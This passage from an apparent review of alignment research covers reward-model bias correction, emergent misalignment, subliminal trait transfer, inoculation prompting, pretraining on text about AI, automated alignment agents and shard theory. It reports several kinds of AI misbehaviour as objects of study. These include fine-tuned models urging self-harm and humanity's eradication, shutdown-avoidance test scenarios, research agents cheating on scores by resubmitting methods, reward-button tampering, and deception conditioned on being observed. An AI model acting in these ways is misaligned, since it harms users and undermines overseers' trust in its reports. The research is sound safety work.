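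Sun and colleagues gained 13.2 points on one model when they found the features using RM-Bench's own answers. Wang and colleagues treat this as SteerRM's strongest result and describe their own gain of 14.2 as comparable. But Sun and colleagues also report larger gains from finding features in one reward model and removing them from another. One model gained 14.2 points on Hard, and its average accuracy rose slightly. Another gained 28.4 points, but its Easy accuracy fell by 37.7.

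Patterning therefore does about as well as SteerRM on this measure, though the comparison is rough because the main results come from different models. SteerRM takes much less compute, because it needs neither the 2,000 GPU-hours of sampling nor a new training run for each target. But it needs a suitable autoencoder and changes the model's internal activity every time it scores an answer, whereas a patterned model runs normally.

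Hard accuracy alone is also easy to raise. Sun and colleagues subtracted the average difference in internal activity between formatted and plain answers. In one model, this raised Hard accuracy from 47.3% to 81.5% but left Easy accuracy at 20.8%. A useful method has to reduce the bias while preserving the model's ability to recognise good answers.

Developers can also collect much more data. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) describes reward models trained on 26 million curated preference pairs, about 350 times as many as Wang and colleagues used. Wang and colleagues cite scores of 95.0% on Normal and 86.5% on Hard for one of these models with 8 billion parameters. Reweighting the smaller dataset fell far short of these scores and did little to improve Normal accuracy. A developer could combine the two approaches by reweighting the larger dataset.

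### Reusing the weights on other models

The cost of patterning would matter less if developers could measure susceptibilities once and reuse the weights. Wang and colleagues trained three other models on the same weighted data, without measuring any new susceptibilities. These are the changes in accuracy with the main target, in percentage points:

| Model | Easy | Hard | RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
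| Gemma 2 2B | −17.7 | +16.0 | −3.2 |
| Gemma 2 9B (source of the weights) | −14.0 | +14.2 | −1.4 |
| Gemma 2 27B | −16.0 | +13.6 | −2.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −2.1 | +2.8 | −0.6 |

Within the Gemma family, the weights worked about as well on the other models as on the one that supplied them. This is useful because a developer could take measurements on a small model and apply them to a larger one. Truong's difficulty in matching checkpoints across training runs might have suggested worse transfer, although that experiment involved a different intervention.

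The weighting had little effect on Llama. Its gain on Hard had a standard error of 1.6, so the gain may not be real. The unweighted Llama model was about as biased as the Gemma models, so a lack of bias can't explain the small effect. Wang and colleagues suggest that good transfer within a model family means the weights capture something about the data itself. But Llama was trained on the same data, so its result limits that interpretation.

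### Benchmark losses as observables

Unlike the earlier patterning experiments, this one used only benchmark losses as observables. Wang and colleagues set a target for the model's behavior, averaged over weights close to the trained ones, without identifying a circuit that responds to length.

They argue that such averages still reflect internal structure, because they depend on how the loss changes as the weights vary. That may be true, but the experiment can't confirm it, since they judged the retrained models only by accuracy. The model may have stopped using length to calculate rewards, or it may have kept that mechanism and learnt another that cancels it on RM-Bench. The study has no internal check like the LLC measurements in the bracket task.

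The study didn't test an obvious alternative, which is to put scores from an ordinary influence function through the same pseudo-inverse. Plain gradient similarity did better than the Bayesian method in the earlier retraining test on Pythia-14M. If it also worked here, most of the sampling would be unnecessary.

Finally, a reward model matters because it is used to train another model, but Wang and colleagues did not train a chatbot with theirs. Liu and colleagues found a correlation of 0.55 between RM-Bench scores and the performance of models trained with the reward models, but they used only four reward models and the *p*-value was 0.07. Other biases will also be harder to specify than style. RM-Bench can change an answer's style while keeping its substance fixed, but flattery is much harder to separate from real quality. *One Bias After Another* (2026) found that simple corrections could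 reduce length bias in current reward models, but sycophancy was harder to correct.

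## Theory against trial and error in choosing alignment data

The patterning team chose the target for its reward model by trying several and comparing the results. AI developers choose most alignment data in a similar way. They propose a dataset or training method, train a model with it, check that the problem has shrunk and that the model has kept its other abilities, and keep what works. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues compare this to alchemy and want an engineering discipline to replace it. But since 2025, researchers have learned a good deal by trial and error about how data affects generalisation, and a theory should at least explain what they found.

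### Emergent misalignment

In February 2025, Betley and colleagues reported fine-tuning GPT-4o, an OpenAI chat model, on coding requests answered with insecure code. The model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming, an effect called emergent misalignment. It told users to electrocute themselves, suggested violence as a way to make quick money and called for eradicating humanity, according to *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026).

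In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026), a model trained on 6,000 examples of code gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight selected questions, but only 6% of the time on a set of 48 fixed in advance. When Betley and colleagues presented the same code as material for a security course, the broad misalignment largely disappeared, so the code alone can't be the cause.

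OpenAI's *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour et al., 2025) soon showed that code wasn't necessary either. Training on bad advice in any of eight subjects, including health, law and car maintenance, produced the same effect, as did reinforcement learning that rewarded wrong answers. A reward contains much less information than a written answer, so broad misalignment must be easy for these models to reach.

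To look for the mechanism, the researchers used a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features to compare GPT-4o's internal activity before and after fine-tuning. Ten features controlled misalignment most strongly. Strengthening one of them, which they named the "toxic persona", made the original model misaligned, and weakening it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models. Training on about 200 harmless examples was enough to suppress the misalignment caused by insecure code.

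No theory seems to have predicted any of this. In the position paper published the same month as the discovery, Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues warned that training can settle on a simple, unintended solution, but they did not predict anything this specific.

There are now several explanations. One is that pretraining leaves a model with representations of many kinds of character, and bad advice strengthens the villainous ones. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, traced such features to web documents about villains and domination. A second is that the model treats the training data as evidence about what sort of author would write it. A third is based on properties of the training process. Domingues and colleagues point out that the evidence for each explanation comes from a different combination of models and datasets,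 so it isn't enough to choose between them.

"Write insecure code" and "be harmful in general" both fit the training data. Another possible explanation, from internal model selection, is that the posterior could favour the general solution if it has a lower LLC. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) reports that Soligo and colleagues found the general solution easier to reach than the narrow one, by measures of efficiency and stability. This is consistent with the explanation, but neither measure is an LLC, and it is easy to fit an explanation to a result that is already known.

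Nadaf tested a related geometric idea on Qwen2.5-14B, an open model. If the loss is flat in the direction of the misaligned persona, moving the model that way barely raises the loss. Near an ordinary minimum, the loss rises with the square of the distance from the bottom, and near a flat one it rises with a higher power. Nadaf measured a power of 2.001, while the same method correctly returned 4.00 for an artificial flat direction. The persona directions were also about seven times as steeply curved as random ones. These results count against the flatness explanation in one model, but the test didn't compare the LLCs of the narrow and general solutions.

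Nadaf's other experiments support the persona account. Removing the persona directions from the model's activity throughout fine-tuning cut misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, but the model also failed to learn the narrow behaviour. Adding the directions to the original model produced misaligned answers up to 45.4% of the time.

Emergent misalignment is also less stable than the early reports suggested. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) reproduced it in *An Emergent Mirage*. A little good data appeared to reverse it quickly, but most of that apparent speed disappeared once they controlled for answer length. Domingues and colleagues tested eight models on 13 datasets and found that models that misbehaved at the same overall rate could do so in very different ways. A theory would need to explain which behaviours change, as well as how often.

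### Subliminal learning

Cloud and colleagues (2025) found that a model can pick up a trait from data that never mentions it. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) describe the procedure in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*. The researchers instruct a "teacher" model to love cats and then have it continue lists of random numbers. They discard any answer that contains anything but numbers and fine-tune a "student" model on the rest. The student then sometimes names the cat when asked for its favourite animal.

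Unlike emergent misalignment, this finding came with a theorem. Suppose that teacher and student start from the same weights *w*₀, and that acquiring the trait moved the teacher's weights by a small amount Δ. Let J be the matrix of derivatives of the model's outputs on the number prompts with respect to its weights. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about JΔ. If the student takes one gradient step of size η to reduce the squared difference, it moves by

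η · JᵀJΔ

The component of this step in the teacher's direction is proportional to |JΔ|², which can't be negative. For example, suppose a model has two weights. The first controls its fondness for cats, and its outputs on number prompts depend on the sum of the two. If the trait raised the teacher's first weight by 1, then Δ = (1, 0), J = (1, 1) and the student moves by η · (1, 1). Its fondness for cats increases even though it was trained only on numbers. In a student with different starting weights, the first weight might control something else, in which case the same step would not have this effect.

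*Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) stresses that the theorem covers only the first step near the shared starting point. *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (Kitkana and Arora, 2026) tested later steps in small networks that classify handwritten digits. The student trained only on extra outputs that stand for no digit, yet it picked up some of the teacher's skill. Its training gradient stayed weakly aligned with the gradient for that skill throughout, and this alignment helped cause the transfer. *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (2026) gives a fuller mathematical account of the same setting.

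The theory does less well in language models. Nief and colleagues used LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that takes less computation because it freezes the original weights and trains small matrices added to them. The rank of these matrices limits how complicated the change can be. In one experiment, the original Qwen2.5-7B mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers about animals. After training on numbers generated by a teacher model that favored wolves, the student mentioned them in 1.0% of answers at rank 2, 50.4% at rank 32 and 22.0% at rank 256. The effect disappeared with full fine-tuning. It also depended on the instructions placed before the conversation. At rank 32, leaving out the standard instructions used in training cut the rate from 50.4% to 12.9%.

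*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) likewise reports no transfer with full fine-tuning in three models, and none with plain gradient descent even when the training loss was just as low. The theorem is simplest to apply in conditions close to these. The results don't contradict it, because it gives the sign of the first step but not its size. However, a developer couldn't have used the theorem to tell which training runs were at risk.

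A shared starting point is not always necessary, either. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) cites work in which traits passed between different models when the prompts covered a broad range of subjects. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) offers a rival account of the usual case, where a shared starting point is needed. It models the teacher as essentially a random network. In this model, a student can recover the trait from the teacher's outputs only if it shares the same random structure.

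### Inoculation prompting

Some of the most useful work has been on stopping unwanted generalisation. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) add an instruction to the training data that asks for the unwanted trait, then remove it when they use the model. In their simplest experiment, they fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on answers to maths questions that were all in Spanish and in capital letters. Without an added instruction, the model learned both habits. When every training example began with "You always speak in Spanish", the model later answered in English, often still in capitals.

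They then tried this on three datasets that cause emergent misalignment. One contained insecure code, another contained answers that cheat on a task, and the third contained only eccentric tastes, such as a liking for out-of-tune recorder solos. A single instruction, "You are a malicious, evil assistant", greatly reduced the broad misalignment in all three, and the models still learned the narrow behaviour. A similarly worded instruction that left out the bad behaviour didn't work.

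Tan and colleagues suggest that the instruction makes the data less surprising. A model told to be malicious is already likely to give bad answers, so training on them should change its general behavior less. The same idea explains why presenting insecure code as teaching material made training on it less harmful. They proposed this informal explanation after seeing the result, but they did test it. They first taught a model that "Alice" writes in capitals and "Bob" speaks Spanish, then used those names as the inoculating instructions. "You are Bob" worked about as well as asking for Spanish directly, but "You are Alice" worked much less well, which the explanation doesn't account for.

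A model trained with this method can still show the trait. Tan and colleagues could bring misalignment back with instructions that mentioned the model's code but didn't ask for anything malicious. Their experiments covered only supervised fine-tuning, though they cite similar results from others in reinforcement learning. Small changes in wording also mattered ("malice" worked better than "evil"), so a developer who uses this method has to find a good instruction by trial and error.

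### Text about AI in pretraining

In one case, researchers had a prediction before they trained anything. Some people had worried that stories and articles about dangerous AI would teach models to behave dangerously, an idea called self-fulfilling misalignment. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested this by pretraining four models with 6.9 billion parameters each, varying only the training text about AI.

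They then gave each model scenarios with two possible actions, one of which was misaligned but tempting, such as avoiding shutdown. They had generated matching synthetic documents for only one of the two sets of scenarios. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action.

| Pretraining data | Questions with matching documents | Questions without |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
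| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| About 1% added text on misaligned AI | 51% | 40% |
| About 1% added text on well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% |

The good examples had a large effect, which extended to questions the added documents didn't cover and persisted after further training. With the same fine-tuning and an instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on documents about well-behaved AI chose badly 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the ordinary model. Adding the documents only in the last tenth of training gave most of the benefit.

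The main effect was in the direction the hypothesis predicted, but other results fit it less well. The bad examples made no difference on questions without matching documents. After fine-tuning, the model trained on them behaved better than the ordinary one, the reverse of what a simple version of the hypothesis implies. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier to train away later. A choice between two written options is also weak evidence about what a model would do when acting on its own.

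### Automated trial and error

If trial and error works, AI agents can do much more of it. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, built agents from Claude Opus 4.8 and gave them ten problems, including deception, flattery and leaking private information. Five agents worked on each problem in parallel for up to 48 hours. They read the literature, proposed a method, trained a small open model for about half an hour on one GPU, saw its score and tried again. They could not copy behaviour from a stronger model or train on the test questions.

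For each of the ten problems, the agents' leading method improved the score on a hidden benchmark. The methods chosen for further testing also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger, and almost all did better in simulated conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour. Variety in the tests mattered, because agents that optimised for only one benchmark didn't find a fix that generalised.

Chen and colleagues also paid 28 researchers with experience in AI safety to propose methods, giving them up to eight hours each. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven problems the researchers worked on, after 6.4 hours on average. An agent cost about $4 an hour in model usage, and a researcher cost $150 an hour. The comparison was uneven because each researcher submitted one idea and couldn't revise it. The agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts, so some of their lead is luck.

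In another experiment, a weaker model, Claude Sonnet 5, chose training data for an early version of Opus 4.8. In about 60 hours, Sonnet found a set of around 2,400 examples that brought Opus's alignment score to 65%. The released version, after Anthropic's full alignment training, scored 72%. But Sonnet had been improving its data against the same kind of audit that produced these scores, and the audit covered only the ten problems.

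No theory of generalisation guided these agents, but they did draw on earlier research. On flattery, 98% of their methods built on one published approach, and in a single comparison, removing the literature review lowered the score from 29.4% to 20.7% of the possible improvement. When Chen and colleagues restricted either the training objective or the data, the objective mattered more, although they tested this in just one run of each kind. This is some evidence against the view that alignment comes down to choosing the right data.

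### Does the steam-engine argument hold?

Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues expect tinkering to fail for advanced AI, as it did for high-pressure steam engines. Their account of steam engines includes both thermodynamics and government investigations into the accidents, but it doesn't show how much each improved safety. They also mention nuclear reactors, which are a better precedent for putting theory first, because physicists understood chain reactions before they built a reactor.

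The findings since 2025 support half of the argument. Ordinary fine-tuning caused failures that experts hadn't expected, in models far from the most powerful conceivable. But trial and error also found those failures, and within eight months it had produced a way to reduce one of them with few resources. The comparison holds only if experiments on weaker models can't reveal the most important failures in time. Chen and colleagues accept that this may be true of some failures. If a problem first appears in the most capable models, or was too minor in earlier ones for anyone to have written a benchmark, automated researchers have nothing to optimise.

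Deep learning reached its present state with almost no theory, but developers improving a model's abilities could use the loss to check whether they were succeeding. They could also use scaling laws to forecast the loss from the size of the model and the amount of data. Researchers found those laws by measurement, so useful predictions don't require a deep theory. Something similar might be possible for alignment. Zhang and colleagues found that emergent misalignment usually rose in a regular way as the loss on the narrow training data fell. A developer could extrapolate a curve like that, but only after discovering that the dataset causes misalignment.

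Others doubt that anyone can understand neural networks well enough to make them safe. The work on personas suggests that partial understanding is possible and already useful, since researchers can increase or decrease emergent misalignment by changing a few internal directions. They learned this from experiments on trained models, not from singular learning theory. More than a year later, several explanations remain possible, so the critics may still be right about how much understanding safety requires.

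The newest objection is that automation lets researchers run so many experiments that theory can't compete. This is convincing for short fine-tuning runs with a good test, but much less so for pretraining, where each of Tice and colleagues' runs took about 20,000 GPU-hours, enough for some 40,000 of the agents' half-hour trials. Running more experiments also doesn't help if nobody can tell a good result from a bad one. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue that much alignment research has this problem, and that automating it could produce convincing work with errors that neither people nor agents notice. (Irving, who now leads Resolution, is one of the four authors.) Chen and colleagues agree that their results may not carry over to such research. They caught agents cheating in 2.4% of attempts, mostly by resubmitting the same method in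 the hope of getting a higher score by chance, and they note that these agents weren't trying hard to hide it.

### What would a theory have to deliver?

A theory could beat trial and error by predicting a dataset's effect before anyone trains on it. The programme's best example is the bracket experiment, in which Wang and Murfet correctly predicted which of two algorithms one altered dataset would favour. However, the networks were small, and Wang and Murfet already knew both algorithms.

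For emergent misalignment, the closest attempt is Nadaf's, which doesn't use singular learning theory. Let M be the average log-probability of a set of misaligned answers minus that of matching aligned answers. If *u* is the direction of the first fine-tuning step on a dataset, then

R = ∇M · *u*

measures how strongly that step pushes the model towards misalignment. Like the gradient-similarity scores used in data attribution, it needs no training run. Insecure code pushed harder than the same code presented as teaching material on 69% of groups of related prompts. R also predicted fairly well which prompts would shift most over 375 steps, with correlations of 0.77 to 0.80.

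But it would have failed as an alarm, because it would have flagged ordinary, harmless chat ahead of insecure code. The push, rescaled to allow comparison between datasets, was 0.0233 for the chat and 0.0192 for the insecure code. Even the comparison between the two versions of the code didn't match the models' behaviour. After training, the models gave misaligned answers 1.8% to 5.2% of the time with insecure code and 4.5% to 8.0% with the teaching version. Zhang and colleagues had partial success with a different approach. They used a model's internal activity on each question before fine-tuning to predict 20% to 50% of the variation in how well it would answer afterwards.

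A theory could also help researchers catch failures that tests miss. Wang and colleagues at OpenAI report that the toxic-persona feature sometimes showed that a training procedure was causing misalignment before the model's answers did. That is an advantage over testing behaviour alone, but they found the feature by studying models that were already misaligned. Patterning has the same weakness. Catching a kind of failure that nobody has seen before would be much stronger evidence for the theory-first approach.

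The remaining possibility is that patterning takes less compute than trial and error. The measurements for the patterned reward model took about 2,000 GPU-hours, as much as 4,000 of the agents' trials, ignoring differences between chips. Patterning is therefore most likely to save compute where a single trial takes a lot of it, as in pretraining, and where measurements on a small model hold for a larger one.

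The comparison between patterning and a simple length rule was too uneven to settle how theory compares with trial and error. In a fairer contest, a patterning team and a group of automated researchers would work on the same problem with the same total computing budget, and both would be scored on a hidden benchmark. Gemma 2 2B would be a convenient model because Chen and colleagues' agents have already trained it to be less deceptive, and the reward-model weights from patterning have worked on it.

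## Shard theory: a rival account of how training forms values

Quintin Pope and Alex Turner proposed shard theory in 2022 as an account of how people, and perhaps neural networks, come to have values. In their view, a person's values consist of many "shards", each of which influences decisions only in certain situations. CHAI's *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary from the Berkeley research centre where Turner worked, gives the example of a friend's smile. The smile triggers the brain's reward circuitry, which strengthens the thoughts that led to the smile, such as the decision to tell a joke. After this happens enough times, the person has a friendship shard.

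Pope told the podcast AXRP (2023) that this explains why people hide biscuits from themselves. Hiding a packet of Oreos makes sense if the sight of one activates a shard that was inactive when the person made the plan to get fit. It would achieve nothing for someone who put one fixed value on Oreos and another on fitness, because they would just weigh the two.

Pope and Turner expect reinforcement learning to affect neural networks in a similar way. An agent's values would then be the lasting effects of the rewards it has received.

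### What reward does to an agent

Turner (2022) argued in *Reward is not the optimization target* that reward changes an agent without necessarily becoming the agent's goal. This was an objection to the usual textbook description of reinforcement learning as teaching an agent to maximise reward.

Suppose a person trains a robot by pressing a button whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. The robot gets better at noticing and collecting rubbish, and eventually works out what the button does. It could press the button itself, but that would train it to press buttons instead of collecting rubbish. If it judges plans by how much rubbish ends up in the bin, it has a reason to leave the button alone.

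One possible objection is that training selects for agents that get a lot of reward, but Turner answers that it selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies reward. If the goal is always the only red object, training can't distinguish an agent that wants reward from one that heads for red things. This is the same underspecification as in the bracket task.

Turner has since narrowed the claim. He first wrote that reward strengthens whatever computations led to it, but corrected this in November 2022 because it isn't true in general. He now says that reward makes certain actions more likely in certain situations. In 2023 he added that the essay covers only "model-free policy gradient" methods, which adjust an agent's behaviour directly, without learning a model of the world to plan with. *when is reward ever the optimization target* records an objection from the writer Gwern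 that reward is the target for a broad range of other algorithms.

Turner has also dropped his argument that agents would form other values before they learned anything about reward, because language models have already read about reward by the time reinforcement learning begins.

### How a shard forms

Consider a made-up robot that has to decide whether to grab. It responds to two features: T is 1 if rubbish is in view, and B is 1 if the walls are blue. Its probability of grabbing is

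p = σ(*a* · T + *b* · B)

where σ is the function that turned reward gaps into probabilities in the reward model. Both weights, *a* and *b*, start at 0, so p is 50%. Whenever the robot grabs and receives a reward of 1, a basic policy-gradient method raises the weight of each active feature by η · (1 − p), where η is the learning rate. Let η be 2.

The robot now makes two rewarded grabs, both with rubbish in view, one in a blue room and one in a white room. If the blue room comes first, both weights rise by 2 · 0.5 = 1. In the white room, p is then 73%, so *a* rises by another 0.54, while *b* stays the same. The table compares this with the opposite order.

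| Order | Weight on rubbish (*a*) | Weight on blue walls (*b*) | Chance of grabbing in a blue room with no rubbish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blue room, then white | 1.54 | 1.00 | 73% |
| White room, then blue | 1.54 | 0.54 | 63% |

The reward had nothing to do with the walls, yet blue walls now make the robot more likely to grab. This influence is a very small shard. It is nearly twice as strong if the blue room came first, because the updates shrink as the robot becomes more confident in grabbing when it sees rubbish.

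A Bayesian learner would treat the two histories identically, because its posterior depends on the average loss over the examples, which is the same in any order. Even in this robot, much longer training on a shuffled mixture of rooms would slowly remove the difference. But a deep network has many separate solutions, so a small early difference might determine which one it reaches.

### The maze-solving network

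The main early experiment used a 3.5-million-parameter network that moves a mouse through random mazes. Other researchers had trained it by rewarding it for reaching a piece of cheese, which was always in the 5-by-5 area at the top right. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, a project that Turner supervised, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) tested the network with the cheese anywhere in the maze. The mouse sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes ignored it and headed for the top-right corner.

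To find out what influenced the choice between the cheese and the corner, they analysed 5,239 mazes in which the routes to the two split at some square. Always guessing "cheese" was right 71.4% of the time, while a statistical model using three distances was right 82.4%. One of these was the straight-line distance from the split to the cheese, which helped predict the choice even after controlling for walking distance. That is surprising for an efficient planner, because cheese just behind a wall can be a long walk away. It fits the idea that cheese has more influence when it looks close.

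Mini and colleagues then found that, about halfway through the network, 11 of 128 channels (grids of activity that roughly map the maze) tracked the position of the cheese. They replaced the activity in these channels with activity recorded in other mazes. This changed the mouse's most likely move at the split in 40% of cases when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, but in only 11% when it was in the same place.

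Setting just one of the 32,768 activations in that layer to a high value could often redirect the mouse. But this worked poorly for places far from the usual route to the corner, and moving the actual cheese worked better than any edit, so the network must have other ways of tracking cheese.

Mini and colleagues also calculated how the network's activity changed when cheese was present. Subtracting this change, the "cheese vector", made the mouse much less likely to go for the cheese. Adding a similar vector for the corner made the mouse more likely to go there. Both interventions worked when applied together, which suggests that the two tendencies are at least partly separate. But adding the cheese vector or subtracting the corner vector had little effect.

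This is good evidence that several tendencies can coexist in one network and that the situation affects which one prevails. It is weaker evidence for shard theory's account of where they come from. Mini and colleagues repeated the behavioural analysis on networks trained with the cheese in smaller or larger areas and found mostly consistent results, but all of these networks had finished training, so the study doesn't show how rewards built up either tendency. Subtracting the cheese vector often had the same effect as hiding the cheese from the network, so the channels may represent where the cheese is rather than a motive to reach it.

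The experimental methods have had more influence than the theory. Pope told AXRP that Turner's team moved on to language models, where they subtracted a model's activity on the word "bad" from its activity on "good". Adding the difference to the model's activity while it wrote a plan made the plan nicer. Later work on emergent misalignment used similar interventions to strengthen or weaken a persona. Turner burned out before writing much about shard theory beyond introductory material.

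### Comparing the two accounts

| | Shard theory | Singular learning theory |
|---|---|---|
| What shapes the network | Separate reinforcement events | The training distribution as a whole |
| Order of training | Can affect which values form | Doesn't affect the posterior, but may affect SGD |
| Competing tendencies | Several coexist in one network | The posterior weighs whole solutions against each other |
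| What researchers measure | Behaviour in different situations, and internal activity | LLCs and susceptibilities |
| Where unwanted goals come from | Things that regularly accompanied reward | Simpler solutions that fit almost as well |

Shard theory has an advantage in reinforcement learning, where an agent's own actions determine which examples it learns from. Turner points out that some textbook algorithms provably find the best available reward, even if it comes from a drug on the other side of the world. Those proofs assume the agent explores everything. A real agent that never tries the drug never receives the reward, so the reward can't shape it. The theory behind patterning mostly assumes a fixed source of independent examples, which leaves out this effect.

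The disagreement about coexisting values is smaller than it looks. In internal model selection, the competing solutions are whole settings of the weights, and the free-energy formula allows a single setting to contain several tendencies. The maze network, for example, is one solution that includes both cheese-seeking and corner-seeking.

What both accounts say about unwanted goals depends on an assumption about what is simple for a network. Pope argues that "always be honest" is easier to learn than "be honest unless the human won't notice", because a deceptive model must respond to tiny clues about whether it will be caught. Daniel Filan, the interviewer, replied that simplicity depends on how the inputs are described. As with LLCs, a short description in English doesn't show that a rule is simple for a network.

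The accounts also lead to different practical advice. In patterning, a designer specifies a target and calculates the training data needed to reach it. Pope would rather copy the process by which people acquire values, because nobody can list everything people care about. He compares this to reproducing a painting. A photograph captures the colours more exactly, but a painter working from the original will reproduce things nobody thought to measure, such as the texture of the brushstrokes. The analogy depends on his belief that brains and deep networks learn in much the same way, a claim that is far from settled.

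### Same data, different order

The clearest test between the accounts would be to train two networks on the same data in different orders. If the strong version of shard theory is right, early rewards can establish values that later training doesn't remove. If training approximates the Bayesian posterior, any difference between the networks should disappear with enough further training.

Shard theorists disagree about how much the order of training experiences matters. Supporters have often listed strong path dependence among the theory's main claims, but Pope says that deep learning "just isn't that delicate / order dependent". He cites an experiment in which image classifiers with different architectures learned to recognise images in a similar order. He also points out that blind people have much the same morality as sighted people, despite very different sensory experience. Neither observation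 tests this directly, because in neither case did the same learner have the same experiences in a different order.

Small networks do show some effects of timing. Lee and colleagues found that removing "dog" from the data could help or harm how well a network learned "cat", depending on when they removed it. In the bracket experiment, neither the random starting weights nor the order of the examples changed which algorithm the networks ended up using on the Almost Nested data. This suggests that timing matters most when the data doesn't determine the algorithm.

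The evidence for larger models is limited and indirect. Tice and colleagues found that identical fine-tuning did not erase the benefit of pretraining on documents about well-behaved AI. But the models they compared were pretrained on different documents, not the same documents in a different order. Most of the benefit also remained when the documents about well-behaved AI came only at the end of pretraining, which counts against the idea that values form mainly in an early critical period.

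A better test would train several copies of one model from the same starting weights on the same examples, but swap an early block of examples with a late one for half of the copies. All copies would then finish training on the same kind of shuffled mixture. Researchers could compare the gap between the two groups with the variation within each group. A lasting gap would show that the posterior is a poor guide to that training run, though it wouldn't refute the mathematics of singular learning theory.

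The accounts also differ on what happens when training continues on the same data. In the robot example, the updates shrink once the robot reliably gets its reward, so an established shard changes less and less. But under internal model selection, a more accurate solution can replace a simpler one long after the simpler one has begun to work well. Carroll and colleagues saw this in small transformers, which switched from ridge regression to memorisation. This result favours the Bayesian account, although fitting linear rules is very different from forming values.

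### Could shards be modes?

The two accounts may be compatible. A mode in a susceptibility matrix pairs a pattern in the data with the parts of the network that respond to it, much as a shard pairs a type of situation with an influence on decisions. The induction circuit would count as a simple shard, since it influences predictions only when text repeats. Pope himself appeals to singular learning theory when he argues that data largely determines how brains and networks generalise.

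The modes can't match shards exactly, because singular value decomposition forces the modes to be at right angles to each other, and there's no reason to expect that of shards. A susceptibility also describes how the posterior would respond to new data, while a shard acts during a decision. Baker and colleagues found almost no correlation between a head's susceptibilities and the effect of switching it off.

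The maze network would be a good place to test the idea. Researchers could measure how each of the 128 channels responds to mazes with cheese in different places and see whether the eleven cheese-tracking channels share a mode. They could then reweight the training mazes along that mode and retrain. If the mouse lost interest in cheese but still went to the corner, they could reasonably treat the mode as a shard.

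### Objections and replies

Many critics find shard theory too vague. It has no rule for counting the shards in a network or deciding where one ends, and with enough shards someone could explain almost any behaviour after the fact. Pope replies that a shard has to come from rewards the learner received. People generally aren't afraid of tall sunflowers, for example, and the theory would have trouble explaining a widespread fear of them, because the brain has no reward circuitry connected with sunflowers.

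But Pope admits that most of the theory's successes explain facts people already knew. He does make some predictions, including that useful AI systems won't pursue the same aim regardless of context. That prediction includes no number or date, so it would be hard to disprove. *Shard Theory*, an overview, describes the programme's goal as explaining the systematic relationship between reinforcement schedules and learned values. Nobody has yet written down that relationship in a form that gives quantities, as the free-energy formula does.

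A more serious objection concerns agents that can examine and change their own values. Critics ask how a collection of shards becomes a capable planner, and whether that planner ends up with a single consistent goal. If it does, shard theory might describe only an early stage of the agent's development, and the final goal could be one that nobody intended.

A reply in the discussion of *contra shard theory in the context of the diamond maximizer* describes an agent that mainly judges plans by how many diamonds they produce. This agent will reject a permanent goal that involves no diamonds, because adopting it would lead to fewer diamonds. This is a good reason to expect an agent to preserve its dominant shard. However, the argument depends on the diamond shard already being strong when the agent settles its values, and a designer needs to know how to make that happen.

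Pope used to think that shards would strike every bargain that benefited them all, leaving the agent with something close to one utility function. He now thinks this would take far too much computation, since the agent would have to predict every situation it might face and how much each shard would matter there. He may be right about a perfect bargain, but an agent could settle for a rough one, or one shard could dominate the rest.

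## Whether goals can be found among the structures

If an agent ends up with a dominant goal, through bargaining among shards or in some other way, a designer would like to find that goal in the network before the agent acts on it. LLCs and susceptibilities can help only if the goal corresponds to something in the weights, and whether it does depends on what a goal is.

### Three meanings of "goal"

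In 2019, Hubinger and colleagues gave the most literal account of goals as structures. They described trained networks that search through possible plans and compare them against an objective represented inside the network. Chess programs similarly score the positions that different moves would lead to. Such an objective would be part of the network, so researchers could hope to find it as they found the induction circuit.

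A goal can also be a disposition, a pattern in what an agent would do across many situations. In this sense, a mouse wants cheese if it goes to the cheese wherever the cheese is and finds another route when a wall blocks the way. A single episode can't establish that the mouse has this disposition. The mouse might behave this way by searching through plans or by relying on a large collection of reflexes.

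A goal can be defined in a third way, using the local posterior. Suppose that disturbing certain weights makes an agent worse at reaching cheese in many mazes that otherwise look different. The losses on those mazes will then rise and fall together across draws from the posterior, and a researcher could call this stable pattern the agent's goal. But those weights might only detect walls, which an agent needs to do no matter what it is trying to reach.

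Researchers can identify a goal from the posterior only if many situations depend on the same goal-related weights. They must also be able to separate those weights from the ones that supply general skills.

### Structural Bayesianism

*Programs as Singularities* (Murfet and Troiani, 2025) gives a reason to expect the posterior to contain information about algorithms. Two algorithms can give the same answer to every input but be affected differently by small errors in their code. The posterior depends on those effects, so it can favour one algorithm over the other. Murfet and Troiani call this view structural Bayesianism.

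Murfet and Troiani's result is about Turing machines, which are idealised computers that read and write symbols on a tape according to a table of rules. A universal Turing machine can run any other machine by reading that machine's table from a second tape. They let the universal machine misread entries in the table with small probabilities. These probabilities vary continuously, so they can serve as weights in singular learning theory.

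For each possible misreading *i* and input *x*, let g_i(x) be the number of ways in which a single misreading of that kind makes the final answer wrong. Near the correct program, the curvature is

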